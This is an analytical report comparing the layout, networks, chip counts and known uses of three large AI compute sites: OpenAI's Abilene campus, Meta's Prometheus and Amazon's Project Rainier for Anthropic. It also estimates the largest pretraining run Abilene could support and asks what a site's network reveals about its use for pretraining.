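OpenAI also trains models at a campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips. Meta is building a cluster called Prometheus in Ohio, and Amazon has built one called Project Rainier for Anthropic, with its main campus in Indiana. All three clusters' networks look designed for very large training runs, but none of the companies has said it will use its site only for pretraining.

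### Eight buildings in Abilene

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program to secure at least 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks the site through satellite images, permits and company statements. Workers began clearing land in May 2024, and the first of eight buildings was running by late September 2025. A year later, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight, with 618 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, 2026, bringing the total to 824 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead need additional power, and the site's two substations have a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

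Epoch AI estimates that the finished campus has the computing power of 1.02 million H100s. At 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip, that is about 408,000 chips, or 51,000 in each building.

Oracle calls the design of the campus network OCI Zettascale10. According to Oracle (2025), such campuses fit within a two-kilometer radius to keep delays between GPUs short for large-scale training. A signal would take only about 20 microseconds to travel the 4 kilometers between opposite edges. As in OpenAI's other MRC networks, each GPU's network card connects to several separate sets of switches.

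In its announcement, Oracle gives no bandwidth for the links between buildings. OpenAI's two-layer design for MRC connects up to 131,072 GPUs, enough for two of the buildings but not three. Connecting all eight would take either a third layer of switches or slower links between several networks, and Oracle does not say there which it chose.

Oracle advertises the same network for inference. It also planned to sell the design to other customers, in clusters of up to 800,000 GPUs.

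### The pretraining run that Abilene could support

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov estimated that the finished campus could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. His method multiplies four numbers:

training operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed × seconds of training

He expected the site to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a total of about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations per second. He assumed the chips would reach 40% of that speed during a training run of 3.5 months, or 9.2 million seconds. The resulting training compute is about 13 times his estimate for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

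Nesov's forecast of the site's size was accurate. With the 408,000 chips that Epoch AI's figures imply, his method gives a total of 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations. If the chips reached only 30% of their peak speed, as Epoch AI assumed in its 10-gigawatt calculation, the total would be 2.8 × 10²⁷. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double either total.

Oracle advertises 16 zettaflops (1.6 × 10²² operations per second) for 800,000 GPUs, which is eight times Nesov's speed for each chip. Oracle is probably counting much lower-precision arithmetic, so using its peak figure in the formula would overestimate the size of the run.

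Nesov calculated the figure for one job using every chip on the campus, so it is an upper limit for a run of that length. OpenAI says that several jobs can share a cluster without slowing each other down. Even if OpenAI did one such run every year, the campus would be free for other work about 70% of the time.

OpenAI might also run short of text. Nesov estimates that a sparse mixture of experts that uses 1/32 of its parameters for each token might learn most efficiently from about 240 tokens per active parameter. At six operations per active parameter per token, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would suit a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion training tokens. The largest training sets he cites, for Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, had 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Repeating a dataset of 40 trillion tokens five times would provide 200 trillion, half of what the run would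 need.

A less sparse model would need about 280 trillion tokens, and repeating 46 trillion tokens six times could nearly supply that. The full run is therefore possible, but its returns would be lower than you would expect from the number of chips, so a company could reasonably choose a smaller run.

Reinforcement learning was the other uncertainty. When Nesov wrote, he saw no public evidence that it remained useful beyond a modest amount of training. If it does remain useful, it could take much of the computing power that he assigned to pretraining in his estimate.

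### OpenAI's known uses of Abilene

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to its post *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The post does not specify whether this included pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. OpenAI published it on April 29, when only the first two buildings were running, with about 102,000 chips, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. GPT-5.5 must therefore have used at most 100,000, about a quarter of the GPUs in the finished campus. Under Nesov's other assumptions, training on 100,000 chips for 3.5 months comes to 9 × 10²⁶ operations.

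It is less clear where OpenAI trained Astra. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions both pretraining and reinforcement learning but names no site. By the end of May, Abilene had about 200,000 chips, but one of Microsoft's Fairwater buildings could also have held the run. If Brockman meant only slightly more than 100,000 GPUs, the run would have fitted in a single two-layer MRC network. (PC Gamer refers at one point to 100,000 "server racks", but at 72 GPUs each these would hold 7.2 million GPUs, so its headline figure of 100,000 GPUs must be the right one.)

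Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on March 12, 2026 that the company was training what he thought would be the best model in the world at Abilene. The web page *GPT 6* quotes him and suggests that he meant GPT-6. GPT-5.5 seems at least as likely, because within seven weeks OpenAI called it the company's smartest model and said it had trained the model at Abilene.

None of these models can have used the whole campus for 3.5 months. If all eight buildings were ready on November 1, such a run would end in mid-February 2027 at the earliest.

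OpenAI was also using Abilene for inference from early on. The July 2025 press report *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* says the company had started "early training and inference workloads" there, about a month after the first racks arrived. OpenAI did not name the models it was running and has not disclosed how it has since divided the site between training and inference. It can also move work to other sites as it gets more capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counts seven US sites in the program, all meant for OpenAI's workloads.

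### Meta's clusters before Prometheus

Before Meta made large language models, it used clusters of about 4,000 GPUs to train models that rank and recommend posts and videos (Meta, 2025). Most jobs used only 128 GPUs. When the company began training language models in 2022, it had to expand its jobs to 2,000 and then 4,000 GPUs within weeks.

In late 2023 Meta built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each sized to use all the power available in one building. It then emptied five working data centers and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months. Meta had designed those buildings for ordinary computing, so an observer could not have inferred from their layout that Meta would later use them for training.

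Mark Zuckerberg announced Prometheus in July 2025 as part of his plan to develop "superintelligence", according to TechSpot's *Meta to invest over $60B in AI data centers*. Meta planned it for 1 gigawatt. One of the company's usual data center regions, with five or more buildings, has only a small fraction of that. Meta therefore combined existing buildings with weatherproof tents and space in neighboring data centers that it does not own. Meta chose this mixture because it could get the power and buildings quickly, and it could have chosen the same mixture for inference.

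### The network that joins Prometheus

Meta connects the buildings through a network layer that it calls backend aggregation, or BAG. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Inside each building, Ethernet switches connect the racks. One of Meta's two designs for this uses three layers of switches, according to Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025).
2. Each building's network connects to a nearby group of larger BAG switches.
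3. The BAG switches connect to one another over longer distances, including between regions.

Chips in a building can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the links to the BAG switches can carry. If every chip sent data to another building at once, each would get about 22% of its normal speed. Meta gives 16 to 48 petabits per second as an example of the capacity between regions. Even the lower figure is 40 times the 400 terabits per second Microsoft states for its whole AI WAN, though Microsoft's network covers much longer distances.

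Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes the fiber that such links use, but doesn't name Prometheus. Meta can use relatively simple transceivers up to about 10 kilometers. Beyond that, each fiber pair carries 51.2 terabits per second, the same as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. At that rate, 16 to 48 petabits per second would take about 310 to 940 pairs. Meta says a single pair of sites now has twice the capacity of the global backbone it had built over the previous ten years.

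These sites are fairly close together. Meta's links need amplifiers along the route only beyond 150 kilometers, and its first links did not need any, so signals on them take at most 0.75 milliseconds each way.

Meta uses switches with large memories for its long links because one 800-gigabit channel over 150 kilometers needs room for about 150 megabytes of data in transit. The older equipment at Colossus may have lacked such large memories.

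Laying this much fiber usually takes years, but the conference site @Scale (2026) describes a project that took months, for the "NAO AI Mega Cluster". The name probably refers to New Albany, Ohio, where Meta is building Prometheus. A company that can install fiber this quickly has less need to buy it years ahead in case it needs it later. Its fiber is therefore somewhat better evidence that it expects to use the link soon, but doesn't show what it will send over the link.

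### More bandwidth than gradients need

The links between Prometheus' regions would have far more capacity than synchronous pretraining needs. For the 2-trillion-parameter model in the Fairwater example, about 0.13 petabits per second was enough, and Meta's lower figure is more than 100 times that.

Meta does not explain how it chose the capacity, but may have based it on the number of GPUs rather than on a particular job. At 800 gigabits per second per GPU, 48 petabits per second would carry the full traffic of 60,000 GPUs. If Meta allowed the same 4.5-to-1 oversubscription between regions as inside them, the link would serve about 270,000 GPUs. A network with that much capacity would let engineers place jobs almost anywhere, and run several at once, without working out which chips communicate most.

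Serving models would not justify this much bandwidth either, so the links suggest that Meta wanted some training jobs to cross between regions. Meta also says it looked for new sites within a limited distance because latency was affecting its clusters' performance. It has been adapting its cluster-management software for "long-distance training across a geographically distributed set of data centers".

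That phrase does not necessarily refer to pretraining. In the same 2025 history, Meta wrote that the industry was "quickly moving beyond the pre-training era", and that reinforcement learning and inference were becoming more important. In *Building Prometheus*, Meta names no specific workload and says only that the cluster will support "new and existing AI experiences across Meta products", which could include recommendations as well as chatbots.

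In October 2026, Meta said it had finished the first phase of Prometheus and used it to train the Muse Wonder family of models, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026). The cluster then had hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta planned to expand it to about a million. Exame does not report how many of the GPUs Meta used for Muse Wonder, whether any single training job ran across more than one building, or how much of the training was pretraining.

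A single job on all one million GPUs would also have to combine several generations of chips. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* lists NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, with Vera Rubin to follow. SpaceX reportedly struggled with such a mixture at Colossus. Meta may find it easier to run each large job on one generation of chips, in which case its biggest run would be much smaller than the cluster.

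It is also hard to tell how far Prometheus extends. In September 2025 Meta described Prometheus's buildings as part of a single region, but by March 2026 it was calling the project a "multi-region data center campus in Ohio" (Meta, 2026). Meta may have expanded the project or begun to use "region" differently, and its engineering posts do not include a map.

### Project Rainier

Amazon announced Project Rainier in December 2024 as a cluster that would spread model training over hundreds of thousands of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024) says the cluster would provide more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its then-current models. The announcement mentioned inference as a use for the servers in general, but not for Project Rainier specifically.

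By late October 2025, seven buildings in Indiana held nearly 500,000 of the chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That is about 70,000 per building. Amazon reportedly plans 23 more buildings there, for a total of over 2.2 gigawatts. *Amazon's Constellation of Compute*, citing The New York Times, says Amazon also planned data centers for the project in other states, including Mississippi.

Amazon describes a two-level network in its account of the finished project. NeuronLink joins four servers, with 16 chips each, into a 64-chip "UltraServer". Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) network connects the UltraServers within and between data centers. In the 2024 announcement, Amazon called the EFA network "petabit scale", but did not say whether that meant the whole network or the links between buildings.

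Amazon and SiliconANGLE both put Project Rainier at nearly 500,000 chips, and SiliconANGLE places all of them on the Indiana campus. So although Amazon says the project is "spread across multiple data centers in the United States", most of the data centers in use by October 2025 may have been neighboring buildings rather than sites in different states. Links between neighboring buildings would be short and much easier to build than a fast connection between Indiana and Mississippi.

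Data Center Frontier's *Amazon’s Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* says that Amazon divided the cluster among several data centers to make better use of power and cooling. That reason would apply to inference too.

Amazon does not say whether one training job has spanned several buildings. A job on 200,000 chips would have needed at least three of the Indiana buildings, so Amazon's original plan makes such a job plausible. But "distributed model training across hundreds of thousands" of chips could also mean several jobs running at once. There is even less evidence of a job that spanned states, since Amazon gives neither the bandwidth nor the distance between its campuses.

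Anthropic uses Project Rainier to train Claude and serve it to customers. Amazon does not name the versions of Claude involved or say how Anthropic divides the chips between training and serving. Amazon says Claude now runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips, but that figure may include chips outside the project.

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium2 for inference as well as training, although Amazon describes the chip as built specifically for training and its name suggests the same. Observers should therefore check how customers use a chip before treating its name as evidence. Google's separate training and inference chips may be a more reliable guide, because a company that can choose between the two has less reason to serve models on the training version.

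### Comparing the three sites

The table summarizes what the companies and the observers who follow them have disclosed about each site.

| | Abilene | Prometheus | Project Rainier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main user | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
| Layout | Eight buildings on one campus | Existing buildings, tents and outside data centers | Seven buildings in Indiana by October 2025, with more sites planned |
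| Bandwidth between buildings or regions | Not public | 16–48 petabits per second between regions, given as an example | Not public |
| Declared use | Training and inference | AI products in general, with software for long-distance training | Training and inference |
| Confirmed use | Training GPT-5.5 | Training Muse Wonder | Training and serving Claude |
| Largest single job | Not public, but at most 100,000 GPUs for GPT-5.5 | Not public | Not public |

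Abilene and Project Rainier both have networks that suggest pretraining, but their declared uses also include other work. Prometheus has the fastest known links of the three, but Meta describes its purpose too vaguely to show whether it planned a mix of uses from the start. An observer therefore can't tell from a giant network whether a site will spend most of its time on pretraining or only a few months a year.

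The three sites reveal much less about how often a builder with no pretraining plans would install the same network. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all pretrain large models, so the work at their sites probably includes pretraining. To estimate the other half of the likelihood ratio, observers would need to see what networks are bought by companies that only serve models or do reinforcement learning.

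Oracle is the nearest example among these builders because it installed the Abilene network for a customer, not for its own large models. But it designed the network with OpenAI, which wanted to train there. Oracle's later sales would be a better test. If customers who only serve models also order several hundred thousand GPUs on one network, such a network will be much weaker evidence of pretraining than it was at Abilene.
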